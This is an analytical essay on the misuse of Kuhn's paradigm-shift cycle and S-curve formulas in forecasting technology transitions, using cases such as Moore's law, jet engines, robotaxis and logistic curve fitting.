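# The misuse of paradigm shifts and S-curves in forecasting technology transitions

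## What the two frameworks say and how forecasters came to use them

Technology forecasters try to predict what a new technology will do, how well it will work, and when and how fast it will spread. Their forecasts of when one technology will replace another often use two patterns, the paradigm shift and the S-curve. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian of science Thomas Kuhn described paradigm shifts, in which a field works for a long time within one set of ideas and then changes fairly abruptly to another. An S-curve is a line on a graph that rises slowly, then fast, then levels off. Forecasters have applied both patterns to computer chips, electric cars and self-driving cars, and both now appear in arguments about when to expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Forecasters misuse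 these patterns when they treat a description of past transitions as enough to date a future one.

### A date for the end of Moore's law

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) applied both frameworks to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He called the shrinking of transistors the fifth "paradigm" of computing, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors. He also called Moore's law an S-curve and wrote that it would end no later than 2019. He expected a sixth paradigm, three-dimensional circuits, to take over then and computing to keep growing, so that around 2023 a thousand dollars would buy the processing power of one human brain.

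Kurzweil derived both dates without using either framework. He got 2019 from the size of transistors, whose features he expected to be only a few atoms wide by then. He got late 2023 from a formula fitted to the record of twentieth-century computing machines, together with an estimate that the brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. The formula has no ceiling (the level at which an S-curve flattens out) and no term for a change of paradigm. In the essay, paradigms and S-curves are his reason for believing that the overall trend would continue after Moore's law ended.

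Theodore Modis, who also favors S-curves, disputed even that. He argued against Kurzweil that every exponential trend in nature eventually proves to be the early part of an S-curve. He estimated that the growth remaining at what Kurzweil calls the "knee" of the curve is only about ten times the growth already achieved by then. Each framework is therefore worth examining on its own terms to see whether a date could be derived from it.

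### Kuhn's cycle

A paradigm, in Kuhn's sense, is the set of shared theories, methods and model solutions within which a scientific field works. Most of the time scientists do what he called normal science, taking the paradigm for granted and using it to solve puzzles. Occasionally they get a result that does not fit, which Kuhn called an anomaly. They usually put anomalies aside and expect somebody to explain them later. If the anomalies pile up, or touch something central, scientists may lose confidence in the paradigm. In this crisis, they patch the old theory in incompatible ways and begin to consider new ones. A revolution happens when most of the field moves to a new paradigm, after which normal science resumes.

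Eighteenth-century chemistry was one of Kuhn's own cases. Most chemists then explained burning by phlogiston, a substance they believed burning materials give off. The theory explained much, such as why a candle goes out in a closed jar (the air can take up no more phlogiston). But metals get heavier when roasted, although the theory implied that they lose something. Several investigators had noticed this in the seventeenth century, but it troubled hardly anyone until chemists began weighing carefully and learned to collect and compare gases. By the early 1770s, according to Kuhn, there were nearly as many versions of the phlogiston theory as chemists working on gases. Antoine Lavoisier then argued that burning materials take up something from the air, which he named oxygen. Within about two decades most chemists had accepted his system, though Joseph Priestley, who had isolated the gas himself,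 never did.

The awkward fact about weight had been in print for more than a century before it helped to bring on a crisis. A chemist in 1700 could not have used Kuhn's account to predict how long that would take. Historians and philosophers have argued over how well the cycle fits the historical record, but even someone who accepts all of it can use it only to predict the order of events, not how long they will take.

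### Two kinds of S-curve

Forecasters use the name "S-curve" for two different graphs. An adoption curve shows how many people, or what share of a market, use a technology over time. It starts slowly because few people own the technology and most have never seen it work. It steepens as buyers copy one another and larger production runs lower the price, then flattens when few potential buyers remain. A performance curve shows how well the technology works, plotted against time or research effort. It starts slowly because engineers are still learning the basics, and flattens as the technology nears a physical or design limit and each gain takes more effort than the last. Both curves have a midpoint, where growth begins to slow.

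The ceiling on adoption depends on how many people could ever want the product, while the ceiling on performance depends on what the product can ever be made to do. A technology can therefore approach its technical limit before most of its customers have bought it, or reach almost every home while its performance is still improving rapidly. Forecasters can't reliably infer a technical limit from slowing sales, or an imminent slowdown in sales from a technical limit.

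But forecasters often treat the two graphs as one. *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), a survey of forecasting methods by the US National Research Council, has a single growth curve for technologies as they are "deployed, developed, and reach maturity or market saturation", although maturity is a stage of the performance curve and saturation is a stage of the adoption curve. Kurzweil similarly gave the speed of computers per dollar and the number of machines connected to the internet as examples of one law.

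### From the history of science to industry

Kuhn wrote about communities of scientists, who decide among themselves what counts as a good theory. The economist Giovanni Dosi applied Kuhn's idea of a paradigm to engineering in a 1982 article, "Technological paradigms and technological trajectories". He defined a technological paradigm as a pattern for solving a chosen set of technical problems, based on particular scientific principles and materials. Engineers who share a paradigm make progress along a "trajectory", his counterpart to Kuhn's normal science. Dosi wanted to explain why innovation goes in some directions and neglects others. Economists had tended to treat it either as a response to demand or as a by-product of new science. He also gave markets and institutions a role in choosing between paradigms, which they scarcely have in Kuhn's account. His theory is mostly about the direction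 of innovation and doesn't predict when the next paradigm will arrive.

Richard Foster, a consultant at McKinsey, combined the paradigm shift with the S-curve for managers in *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage* (1986). He argued that a technology improves along an S-curve until it nears its limit, and that a new technology then starts its own curve. He called the break between the two a discontinuity, and held that at such moments the established firm's experience and scale stop protecting it. The resemblance to Kuhn is plain. According to Justin Fox's article "The Disruption Myth" in *The Atlantic* (2014), Foster reached his theory after several years of research and a close reading of Kuhn's book. Fox's account is the only evidence given here for that influence. In an interview with Consulting Magazine about a later book, Foster discusses Joseph Schumpeter, the economist of "creative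 destruction", but does not mention Kuhn.

Foster's curve plots performance against effort, so using it to predict a date also requires a forecast of how quickly companies will put in that effort. His theory is about performance, but a favourite illustration of a discontinuity uses adoption figures. Electronic cash registers went from 10 per cent of the market in 1972 to 90 per cent four years later, and NCR, the leading maker of the older machines, suffered large losses and mass layoffs.

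Foster said in the same interview that Clayton Christensen's *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997) "picked up on" his observation that leadership in an industry changes hands during discontinuities. Christensen had begun by examining the limits of the idea in *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve. Part II* (1992), where he used the history of the disk drive industry to ask how useful S-curves are to managers planning new technology. In *Explaining the Attacker's Advantage* (1995), whose subtitle begins "technological paradigms", Christensen and Rosenbloom found that established disk drive firms led in every kind of new technology, including radical kinds, as long as their existing customers wanted it. Newcomers won where a technology served a different and still emerging group of customers.

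Christensen and Rosenbloom also linked the two S-curves that Foster had treated as one in his cash register example. A product can improve faster than its buyers' needs grow. A cheap disk drive that is too small for the makers of large computers may be good enough for them after some years of improvement, and the newcomer can then attack the main market. In principle, a forecaster can estimate when this will happen by projecting the technology's performance and the customers' requirements to find the year in which the first overtakes the second, but the estimate depends on both trends continuing.

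Later industry writing still used "paradigm" to signal dramatic change, but dropped most of Kuhn's meaning. In a study of the car industry in 2030, McKinsey wrote of "a paradigm shift to mobility as a service". Morgan Stanley published *Autonomous Cars: Self-Driving the New Auto Industry Paradigm*, a report based mainly on brainstorming sessions with car executives, according to Gardner Business Media's *Forecast*. In both, a paradigm is just the dominant way of doing things. Neither identifies an anomaly or a crisis, so they don't follow even the order of events in Kuhn's cycle.

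### Three dates, and what makes a forecast testable

The question "When will self-driving cars arrive?" has at least three answers. The capability date is when a technology can first do the job at the required standard. The launch date is when a product that does the job first goes on sale or enters open public service. The adoption date is when use reaches a stated share of the market. These dates can be years or decades apart, and an adoption curve cannot begin before the launch date.

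In *Rethinking Transportation 2020-2030*, Arbib and Seba (2017), the founders of the think tank RethinkX, separated these stages more carefully than most. They forecast that fleets of self-driving electric taxis would provide 95 per cent of passenger miles in the United States by 2030. The process would start when regulators approved driverless cars for widespread use on public roads, which depended on the technology being ready. They judged 2021 the most likely year for approval. Adoption would then follow an S-curve and take less than ten years, because a ride would cost at most a quarter as much per mile as buying and running a new car.

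This combines two forecasts, a conditional one of 95 per cent within ten years of approval and a calendar one for 2030. The calendar forecast also depends on the estimate that approval would come in 2021. If approval comes five years late, the calendar forecast will probably be wrong, while the conditional one will still be untested. An S-curve describes only the period between launch and adoption, so it cannot predict when engineers will finish or regulators will agree.

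A timing forecast needs a quantity, a threshold, a date and an uncertainty range so that people can score it later. An invented example is "Battery-electric cars will reach half of new-car sales worldwide between 2032 and 2038, with 80 per cent confidence". Arbib and Seba supplied the first three, which is much more than many forecasters do. They considered uncertainty in costs, calculating that the 2021 price of a ride would range from 6.8 to 24.5 cents a mile under different assumptions, but gave the starting year as a single best guess.

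Leaving out a part makes a forecast hard to refute. A Morgan Stanley chart that HuffPost described in 2014 dated the beginnings of an autonomous-car "utopia" to 2026, but nobody could measure whether a utopia had begun. McKinsey's study forecast that fully autonomous cars would make up "up to 15 percent" of new cars sold in 2030, once technical and regulatory problems were resolved, and any result from zero to 15 percent is compatible with that. For electrified vehicles, including hybrids, it forecast 10 to 50 percent of new sales in the same year. That range is very wide, but a result below 10 percent or above 50 percent would refute the forecast.

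Keeping the three dates apart also matters when checking a past forecast. In 2025, Bradd Libby's *From Prediction to Reality* reviewed Arbib and Seba's forecast for RethinkX and counted it in their favour that robotaxi services had launched, starting in large cities as they had predicted. But their headline forecast was about adoption, and Libby gave no figure for robotaxis' share of passenger miles.

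The National Research Council committee preferred to judge a forecast by whether people can act on it rather than by its accuracy, since nobody can know beforehand whether it is accurate and a wrong forecast may still lead to a better decision. That is reasonable for a forecast meant to help planners imagine more possibilities, but less so for one that gives a specific year. A company that scraps a factory because a transition is forecast for 2030 has good reason to ask how often such dates have been right.

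### Why forecasters keep using them

The appeal of S-curves is understandable, because people who plan around new technology need dates. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, Kurzweil has said he began studying technological change because so many technology businesses build what they set out to build but bring it to market at the wrong time. The usual alternative to an S-curve is a linear forecast, which has a poor reputation. Arbib and Seba argue that mainstream forecasts for solar panels and mobile phones underplayed the speed of change because they were linear. A forecaster who expects an S-curve will at least not take a small market share as proof that a technology won't spread.

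The S-curve also recurs because adoption speeds up as buyers imitate one another and costs fall, then slows as new customers run out. RethinkX's *The disruption of labour by humanoid robots* recalls that New York's Fifth Avenue had a single car among the horses in 1900 and a single horse among the cars in 1913, and claims that "disruptions of all kinds follow this same pattern". Kuhn adds a warning that experts trained in one way of working tend to judge a newcomer by the old standards, and NCR's troubles suggest that this happens in business too. Together, the two frameworks describe a series of stacked S-curves, in which each technology levels off as the next takes over and the overall trend keeps rising. Computing followed this pattern for most of the twentieth century.

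All of this supports a forecast that a change will be faster than its early years suggest, but it doesn't establish the pace. Forecasters usually take that from an analogy with an earlier transition. Libby defends the ten-year span for robotaxis partly by citing "many similar disruptions in the past". The National Research Council committee treats analogy as a forecasting method separate from curve fitting. It recommends that at least five experts name as many comparable cases as they can and rate how similar each one is, before anyone derives an outcome by rules fixed in advance. The choice of cases matters a great deal. Electronic cash registers went from a tenth of their market to nine-tenths in four years, while RethinkX's *When will the disruption of labor occur* gives around 15 years as the typical time for a market like that for humanoid robots to mature.

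## What Kuhn's theory can and cannot predict

Forecasters who use Kuhn's cycle to argue that one technology will soon replace another seldom write the argument out. It has four steps:

1. The established approach shows anomalies, which in a technology may be tasks it cannot do.
2. Anomalies mean that the field is in crisis.
3. A crisis ends when a new approach replaces the old one.
4. Therefore the replacement is near.

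Kuhn's cycle gives only an order of events, so it can't show that a paradigm shift is near, even if every premise is true. The premises also have exceptions, and many of the best examples come from Kuhn's own *Structure of Scientific Revolutions*.

### From anomalies to crisis

Every theory has anomalies, so a forecaster can't use their presence to predict whether a paradigm will collapse next year or last another two centuries. Kuhn thought the puzzles of normal science exist only because no paradigm completely solves its problems.

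Many anomalies are also resolved without a new theory. For sixty years after Newton's original calculation, calculations from his theory gave only half the observed motion of the moon's perigee, the point where the moon comes closest to the earth. A few people proposed changing the law of gravity. In 1750 Alexis Clairaut showed that the mathematics had been wrong and the theory could stand. A forecaster in 1740 who took this large, famous and stubborn anomaly as a sign that Newtonian physics was about to fall would have been more than 150 years early. Mercury's orbit also disagreed with Newton's theory, and physicists eventually needed a new theory to explain it. But Kuhn notes that this discrepancy had no role in creating the crisis that led to general relativity. Before the two problems were solved, astronomers had no reliable way to tell which one would require a new theory.

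Kuhn asked what makes an anomaly serious enough to start a crisis, and concluded that there is probably no fully general answer.

### From crisis to replacement

In the first edition of his book, Kuhn held that every crisis ends with a new candidate for paradigm. In the 1970 second edition, he allowed three endings. Normal science may solve the problem, or scientists may set it aside for a later generation with better tools. A new candidate appears only in the third case, and a battle over whether to accept it follows. Kuhn doesn't estimate how common each ending is. He also held that scientists never give up a paradigm until they have another to adopt, so a forecaster needs evidence about the challenger as well as a list of the incumbent's failures.

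A crisis may not come before the new paradigm. Kuhn acknowledged that a new paradigm often emerges, at least in early form, before a crisis has gone far. Thomas Young published his wave theory of light when the trouble in optics was still almost unnoticeable. In a 1969 postscript, Kuhn called crises only "the usual prelude" to revolutions.

*Scrutinizing Science* (1988), edited by Arthur Donovan, Larry Laudan and Rachel Laudan, tested such claims. According to Perry's seminar handout *Laudan, Laudan, Donovan, Ch 1 of Scrutinizing Science* (2022), the editors complained that Kuhn and other philosophers of his school often used history to illustrate their models without systematically testing them. The editors restated the models as separate factual claims in neutral language, and contributors compared groups of these claims with episodes in the history of science. One claim was that new "guiding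 assumptions", the project's term for something like a paradigm, appear only after scientists have begun to doubt the old ones.

The case studies supported Kuhn's claim that large guiding theories exist and matter in the physical sciences, but not his claim that scientists treat anomalies as insignificant. The chapter on early quantum theory argued that scientists come to see their basic assumptions as gravely problematic when alternatives show success or great promise. This reverses the order of events that forecasters borrowed from Kuhn, in which the crisis comes first. On the chapter's account, a crisis is partly a result of having a rival theory, so it is the wrong first sign for a forecaster to look for.

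Chemistry is a harder case for Kuhn because he used it as a main example. In *Kuhn and the Chemical Revolution*, Blumenthal (2013) dated the crisis to 1785, after Lavoisier had largely completed his theory. Blumenthal drew on the work of Carleton Perrin, who also wrote the chemistry chapter in *Scrutinizing Science*. Lavoisier's 1774 book dissented only slightly from the phlogiston theory. In 1777 he suggested that the phlogiston theory would be in trouble if he could explain combustion without phlogiston, then avoided confrontation for six years. News of the composition of water in 1783 let him fill out his own theory, and in 1785 he attacked phlogiston openly. French chemists felt a general sense of crisis and divided into rival camps only after that attack. One of his assistants later recalled that Lavoisier had been "truly alone in his opinion" until 1785.

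The philosopher Paul Hoyningen-Huene disagrees. He considers the chemical revolution an excellent example of Kuhn's theory and places the crisis in the mid-1770s, when chemists were struggling to explain why metals gain weight when roasted. Blumenthal replies that chemists went on interpreting the weight gain within the phlogiston theory, and that almost none of them recognised a crisis at the time. Historians may reasonably call a difficulty a crisis even if the people involved didn't notice it, but a forecaster can hardly use it as a warning sign. A survey of French chemists in 1780 would probably have found most of them content with phlogiston.

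These tests have weaknesses. Perry points out that the case studies in *Scrutinizing Science* all came from the physical sciences, that a single author judged each one, and that restating the models as separate claims distorted them somewhat. The philosopher Thomas Nickles also objects that powerful methods in science nearly always depend on their context, so the search for general rules may be misguided. If he is right, this weakens the editors' conclusions as well as any forecast that assumes all fields change in the same order.

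### How long acceptance took

Kuhn does say how long some scientific theories took to win acceptance. Copernicus made few converts for almost a century after his death in 1543. Newton published the *Principia* in 1687, and more than half a century passed before scientists generally accepted his work, particularly on the European continent. According to Kuhn, few of Lavoisier's contemporaries took more than a decade to conclude that his theory fitted the observations better than Priestley's.

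The longest of these periods is about ten times the shortest. They also measure different things, since a theory can have many converts well before it is generally accepted, and Kuhn doesn't say what share of scientists he meant. Averaging the three would give a typical delay of fifty-odd years, which would be badly wrong for two of them.

Kuhn's estimate of the time between a crisis and a new theory is less useful to a forecaster than it looks. He examined the crises before Copernicus, Lavoisier and Einstein, and found that, except for Copernicus, the breakdown came no more than "a decade or two" before the new theory. That leaves only two cases, and if Blumenthal's dates are right, Lavoisier's case does not fit either. Kuhn also chose episodes that he knew had ended in revolution. Estimating how soon a crisis leads to a new theory would require counting the crises that ended in other ways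 too. Even then, the estimate would only cover the time until somebody announced the theory, and Copernicus's theory did not have many supporters until almost a century after he announced it.

Kuhn's theory doesn't include dates for paradigm shifts, partly because he left out much of what determines them. He wrote that in a mature science, outside factors such as the social pressure for calendar reform mainly affect when a breakdown happens, how easily people recognise it and where it first occurs. He called such issues "immensely important" but "out of bounds for this essay". Economic and political conditions are among the first things a forecaster would want to know when estimating a date.

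One study suggests that the ages of the people in a field are a poor guide to the pace of a scientific revolution. Kuhn quotes the physicist Max Planck's remark that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. If that were generally true, a forecaster could use scientists' ages to estimate how quickly a new theory would prevail. David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested the idea in "Planck's Principle" (1978), using 67 British scientists and their responses to Darwin's theory of evolution in the decade after he published it in 1859. Those who still rejected evolution after 1869 were older on average than those who had accepted it. But among the scientists who changed their minds, the older ones did so about as quickly as the younger ones, and age explained less than a tenth of the variation in acceptance. The study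 covers only one theory in one country.

### Engineers who did not wait for a failure

Technology adds a further difficulty, because engineers sometimes abandon an approach that still works well. Edward Constant described such a case in *The Origins of the Turbojet Revolution* (1980). By the late 1920s, aerodynamic theory implied that a well-streamlined aircraft could approach the speed of sound, but that a propeller could not take it there. The tips of a propeller's blades spin as well as move forward, so they reach the speed of sound before the aircraft does, and the propeller then loses efficiency. Theory also suggested that much better gas turbines were possible. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany independently set out to replace the propeller with a jet.

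Constant used the term "presumptive anomaly" for cases where a conventional technology has not yet failed, but science indicates that it will fail under some future conditions or that a very different technology would do much better. In April 1939 a propeller-driven Messerschmitt set a world speed record of about 755 kilometres an hour. The first turbojet aircraft flew four months later. Anyone waiting for a crisis among the makers of propeller aircraft would have missed the change, so the absence of a crisis is not good evidence that an established technology is safe from replacement.

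But a presumptive anomaly does not give a date either. Aerodynamic theory predicted the range of speeds at which propellers would lose efficiency, but not when anyone would build a working alternative. Whittle applied for his turbojet patent in January 1930, and the first jet airliner did not enter passenger service until 1952. How long this took depended on progress in compressors and heat-resistant metals, on money, and on a world war.

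*The Nature of Technological Knowledge* (1984), a collection of essays edited by Rachel Laudan, examines a question raised by Constant's case: whether models of scientific change fit technology at all. Constant's essay kept Kuhn's emphasis on communities of practitioners but placed them in a hierarchy. An aircraft contains an engine, which contains a compressor, and a radical change at one level may leave the others much as they were. Peter Weingart stressed that economic and political considerations, as well as engineers' own standards, shape technical choices.

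Laudan's own essay treated technological change as problem solving and listed five sources of problems. Some problems come directly from the environment, and no existing technology addresses them. Others arise when a technology fails in use, when engineers try to extend a past success, or when connected technologies are out of balance, as when one part of a system holds back the rest. The fifth source is Constant's presumptive anomalies. The borrowed inference starts from the failures of an existing approach, so it covers only some of the ways a new technology gets started.

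### What markets change

According to Kuhn, only fellow specialists judge a scientist's work, and one of their strongest unwritten rules forbids appeals to heads of state or the general public. He contrasted the scientist, who can choose problems that look solvable, with the engineer, who often has to work on whatever is urgent. Customers do much of the choosing between technologies, and many neither know nor care about the anomalies that worry engineers. A fall in price can start a transition even when the old technology has no new faults, and a cheap product can survive for decades with faults that everyone knows about.

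Old and new technologies can also coexist. Kuhn wrote that scientific revolutions end in total victory for one camp, and thought that two paradigms could only rarely coexist peacefully in a mature science. But airlines fly jets on long routes and still use turbine-driven propellers on many short ones. Whether the jet has "replaced" the propeller depends on the threshold a forecaster chooses, and Kuhn's theory provides no basis for choosing one.

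People may not recognise a revolution until long after it has begun. Textbooks often date quantum theory to a paper that Max Planck published in 1900, but *Max Planck* (2000), an article in *Physics World*, calls him a "reluctant revolutionary" who did not immediately realise the consequences of his work. In chemistry, by contrast, Lavoisier's contemporaries already saw a revolution in progress, according to a judgement quoted by the historian Frederic Holmes (1995). Priestley, who opposed the revolution, wrote in 1796 that it had been great, sudden and general, although Lavoisier's full theory was by then more than ten years old.

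Whether a change seems revolutionary also depends on the observer's field. Kuhn observed that astronomers could treat X-rays as just an addition to knowledge, while the discovery overturned a paradigm for physicists working on radiation and cathode rays. He thought a revolution might involve a community of fewer than twenty-five people. When someone in an industry announces a paradigm shift, the change may therefore be a real upheaval for a few specialists but make little difference to what people buy.

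### The cycle applied to a management theory

Marabel Riesmeier's business paper *Application of Kuhn's theory of scientific revolution to the theory development of disruptive innovation* applies the whole cycle to a current case, Christensen's theory of how small entrants displace established firms. Because her subject is a theory about technology, which researchers accept or reject, many of the problems with markets do not arise, and it should be a relatively favourable case for Kuhn.

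Riesmeier places the crisis in the years before 1997, when several accounts of innovation were competing and Christensen had pointed out the limits of the S-curve model. She dates the revolution to the publication of *The Innovator's Dilemma* that year and regards the period since as normal science, with researchers applying the theory to newspapers, Airbnb and treatments for rare diseases. She considers two possible anomalies. She attributes the first, a dispute over how to define disruption, mostly to misunderstanding. She takes the second, doubt about whether the theory can predict anything, much more seriously. In a 2015 study, Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh asked experts about 77 cases that Christensen and a co-author had presented as disruptive. The experts often disagreed that the cases met the theory's central criteria, such as established firms offering more than their customers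 needed.

The historical part of this analysis is less secure than it looks. Riesmeier writes that none of the earlier theories had become dominant. In Kuhn's scheme, that describes a field before its first paradigm at least as well as one in crisis. Anyone who already knows that a successful theory arrived in 1997 can easily find disorder in the years before it.

Riesmeier writes that a revolution "must follow" if normal science keeps failing to deal with its anomalies, although Kuhn allowed scientists to put the problem aside. She calls Kuhn's framework predictive, but her main prediction is that researchers will either resolve the doubts about disruptive innovation or see the theory break down. That covers most possible outcomes and has no date. Her prediction that disputes over definitions will not fundamentally threaten the theory is more specific, but also has no time limit.

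The paper is more useful as a guide to research. It points out that the theory of disruptive innovation assumes different people can agree on whether a given case is disruptive, and it cites evidence that they often cannot. Researchers could test that assumption soon, without accepting any claims about revolutions.

### Kuhn as a source of questions

The best defence of Kuhn in forecasting is that he helps people find such assumptions. Kuhn had no general rule for when an anomaly becomes serious, but his cases suggest what to look for. The failure to detect the earth's motion through the ether, the medium that supposedly carried light, called basic principles of physics into question. Errors in astronomy mattered more because they hindered calendar design. Better techniques made the old puzzle of the roasted metals harder to ignore. A forecaster can ask whether a technology's known failures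 involve a basic principle, whether they block a use that people urgently want, and whether new instruments are making them more obvious. The propeller's problem in 1930 came from how air behaves near the speed of sound, so better workmanship would not remove it.

Kuhn also gives reasons why experts inside a field might miss a change. He described an experiment in which Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman briefly showed people playing cards, some of them in the wrong colour, such as a red six of spades. Even with forty times the exposure that people needed to recognise normal cards, more than a tenth of the anomalous cards were still not identified correctly. Kuhn treated this as a simple model of scientific discovery. The experiment shows that expectations can keep people from seeing what is in front of them, but forecasters cannot use it to estimate how often engineers misjudge their own field.

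Kuhn thought the inventors of new paradigms were almost always very young or new to the field, though he admitted that this generalisation badly needed systematic study. It is at least a reason to consult people from neighbouring fields, but not a reason to dismiss insiders. Insiders keep working on the existing paradigm's problems because they are confident it will eventually solve them, and that confidence proved justified in the case of the moon's perigee. A forecaster will learn more by asking experts which assumptions their confidence depends on and what result would change their minds.

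Early comparisons between old and new can also mislead. Kuhn pointed out that Copernicus's system was neither simpler nor more accurate than Ptolemy's when it appeared. A challenger that performs no better than the incumbent may therefore still win. But Kuhn also wrote that most proposals for new theories turn out to be wrong, so a weak start is not evidence that a challenger will succeed.

None of these uses requires a timetable. The philosopher K. Brad Wray defends Kuhn on similar grounds, arguing that he provides a useful framework for understanding how social factors contribute to scientific knowledge. That framework can help a forecaster ask why a group of experts agrees and what would end their agreement. In 1930, a forecaster using it might have asked aircraft designers what they were assuming about propellers. Predicting when jets would replace propellers would still have required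 aerodynamics, metallurgy and a guess about military budgets.

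## Why early data cannot date the bend in an S-curve

Unlike Kuhn's cycle, an S-curve has a formula that includes time, so anyone who knows the formula's constants can calculate when a technology will reach a given share of its market. But forecasters have to estimate those constants from the early part of the curve, where the ceiling has almost no effect.

### The logistic curve

The commonest formula for an S-curve is the logistic curve, which combines imitation among buyers with a shrinking supply of new ones. If y is the level of adoption at time t, then:

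dy/dt = ky(1 − y/L)

The left side is the speed at which adoption rises, and L is the ceiling. The constant k is the growth rate at the start, when y is tiny, the bracket is close to 1 and the curve is almost exactly exponential. With k = 0.50 and time in years, adoption at that stage grows by about 65 per cent a year. As y rises, the bracket shrinks and the growth rate falls.

To find y at a given date, first collect everything that contains y on one side:

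dy/y + dy/(L − y) = k dt

Integrating both sides gives:

ln(y/(L − y)) = k(t − t₀)

Here t₀ is a constant. When t equals t₀ the right side is zero, so y equals L − y, and adoption is exactly half the ceiling. The product y(1 − y/L) is also largest at that level, which means that growth stops speeding up there and begins to slow. So t₀ is the midpoint. Solving for y gives the usual form of the curve:

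y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

### Other formulas

Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*, applied this curve to cases where a new technology replaces an old one. They assumed that the replacement would eventually be complete, so the ceiling is 100 per cent. If s is the new technology's share of the market, written as a fraction, the formula becomes:

ln(s/(1 − s)) = k(t − t₀)

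Plotted this way, the S-curve is a straight line with slope k that crosses zero when the share is 50 per cent. Electronic cash registers, which went from 10 to 90 per cent of their market in four years, had a k of about 1.1. The method is tempting because anyone with a few early market shares can draw a line through them and read off when the new technology should reach half the market. Fisher and Pry found that the model fitted existing data on a wide variety of substitutions remarkably well, but fitting a substitution that has largely happened is much easier than extending a line from its first few points.

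The marketing scholar Frank Bass published another popular model in 1969. As Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, it divides the reasons for buying into two:

dF/dt = (1 − F)(p + qF)

F is the fraction of eventual buyers who have already bought. The parameter p measures how readily people buy on their own initiative, and q measures how strongly existing buyers influence the rest. If p is zero, the formula is a logistic curve with k equal to q. Sales peak ln(q/p)/(p + q) years after launch, which is nine years if p is 0.01 and q is 0.40 (values chosen for illustration). A forecaster also has to estimate the total number of eventual buyers, because F is a fraction of that total.

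An article in Communications of the ACM presents p and q as quantities that managers can measure from initial adoption data, and says the resulting curve can help them estimate the total size of their market and the time of peak sales. It illustrates this with a curve fitted to Tesla's sales from 2008 to 2020. The curve follows those sales closely, but the close fit doesn't test the market size that the curve implies.

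Two further formulas change where the bend comes. The Gompertz curve has the form:

y = L × e^(−e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Its percentage growth rate falls steadily from the start, and its midpoint comes at 37 per cent of the ceiling instead of 50. The Richards curve adds a shape parameter, β, to the logistic equation:

dy/dt = ky(1 − (y/L)^β)

With β = 1 this is the logistic curve. Smaller values move the midpoint down towards 37 per cent of the ceiling, and larger ones move it up. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026), an Oxford doctoral thesis, reports that a β of about two-thirds fits a collection of 120 mature technologies, which puts the midpoint at 46 per cent.

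The choice of formula matters even to a forecaster who waits for the bend. Suppose growth in ownership peaks when 10 per cent of households own a product. On a logistic curve the ceiling would be 20 per cent, but on a Gompertz curve it would be 27 per cent.

### Two curves that start alike

An invented example shows how little forecasters can learn from early data. Two technologies each start with 1 per cent of their markets and follow logistic curves. One has a ceiling of 100 per cent and a growth rate (k) of 0.50, while the other has a ceiling of 20 per cent and a k of 0.55.

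| Year | Ceiling 100%, k = 0.50 | Ceiling 20%, k = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| 1 | 1.64% | 1.67% |
| 2 | 2.67% | 2.73% |
| 3 | 4.33% | 4.30% |
| 5 | 11.0% | 9.0% |
| 7 | 25.1% | 14.2% |
| 10 | 60.0% | 18.6% |

Up to year 3 the two technologies' yearly figures differ by only about 2 per cent, because the second's slightly higher growth rate makes up for its lower ceiling. Few market surveys are precise enough to detect that difference. By year 10 the first technology has most of its market and the second has almost stopped growing. The first curve reaches its midpoint at 9.2 years and the second at 5.4, so in year 3 the slowdown could be a little over two years away or more than six. The gap only becomes obvious around year 5, when the second curve is already near its midpoint.

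The two midpoints are much closer together than the two ceilings. For a young technology, doubling the ceiling delays the midpoint by only about ln 2/k years, because exponential growth covers the extra distance quickly. The delay is 1.4 years when k is 0.50 and seven years when k is 0.10, so slow transitions are much harder to date. A forecaster of a fast-growing technology may get a tolerable date from a poor estimate of the ceiling, provided that growth continues at the early rate until the ceiling begins to slow it.

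### What the early data leave out

*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains the problem by splitting the logistic equation into a growth term, ky, and a damping term, 1 − y/L. Early data show clearly how fast adoption is multiplying, but the ceiling, L, appears only in the damping term, which barely changes at first. At 1 per cent adoption, the damping term is 0.99 for a ceiling of 100 per cent and 0.95 for a ceiling of 20 per cent. A forecaster has to detect that small difference in noisy data to estimate the ceiling.

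In a study of a similar growth model, Daly and colleagues calculated how sensitive the data are to each constant. Early on, the data depend strongly on the initial growth rate, k, and hardly at all on the ceiling, L. After the midpoint this reverses, and new readings help to estimate the ceiling but add little information about the initial growth rate.

Three perfect readings would be enough to work out all three constants of a curve known to be logistic. But a logistic curve assumes that damping grows in proportion to adoption, and nothing guarantees that it does. Sandberg and colleagues give the example of a technology that meets no resistance until it reaches half its ceiling. Until then its growth is purely exponential, whatever the ceiling is, so even infinitely many perfect readings from that period would fit a low ceiling and a high one equally well. Statisticians would call the ceiling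 unidentifiable from these readings, because no amount of such data could determine it.

A simulated epidemic shows how this could happen with real populations. The model puts 10 per cent of people in one group and 90 per cent in the other. In one version, most of the large group is immune. In the other, nobody in the large group is immune, but infected members take ten days to become infectious. Both versions produce the same case numbers for about 18 days and then diverge sharply. Nobody could tell the versions apart from the early case numbers, so a forecast based on them would be the same for both.

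The same can happen with a new product. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict*, a shorter account of the argument, points out that early sales come entirely from enthusiasts. If everyone else has different reasons for buying or refusing, the early figures may contain no information about where the curve will bend. A forecaster could learn more by interviewing people who have not bought the product than by measuring early sales more precisely.

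Forecasters have been warned for decades that partial early data do not determine the constants of an adoption curve. *Predicting consumer-technology ownership without a diffusion history* (2026) cites papers from 1980 and 1986 on this point.

### Why the fitted midpoint lands near the present

A fitting program returns a ceiling and a midpoint even when the data contain little information about either. These estimates tend to place the midpoint too early. Sandberg and colleagues simulated an epidemic and repeatedly fitted a logistic curve as new case numbers came in. Until the real midpoint arrived, each fit placed the midpoint close to the date of the analysis, so the estimate kept moving later. Anyone following these forecasts would have expected growth to slow soon at almost every stage.

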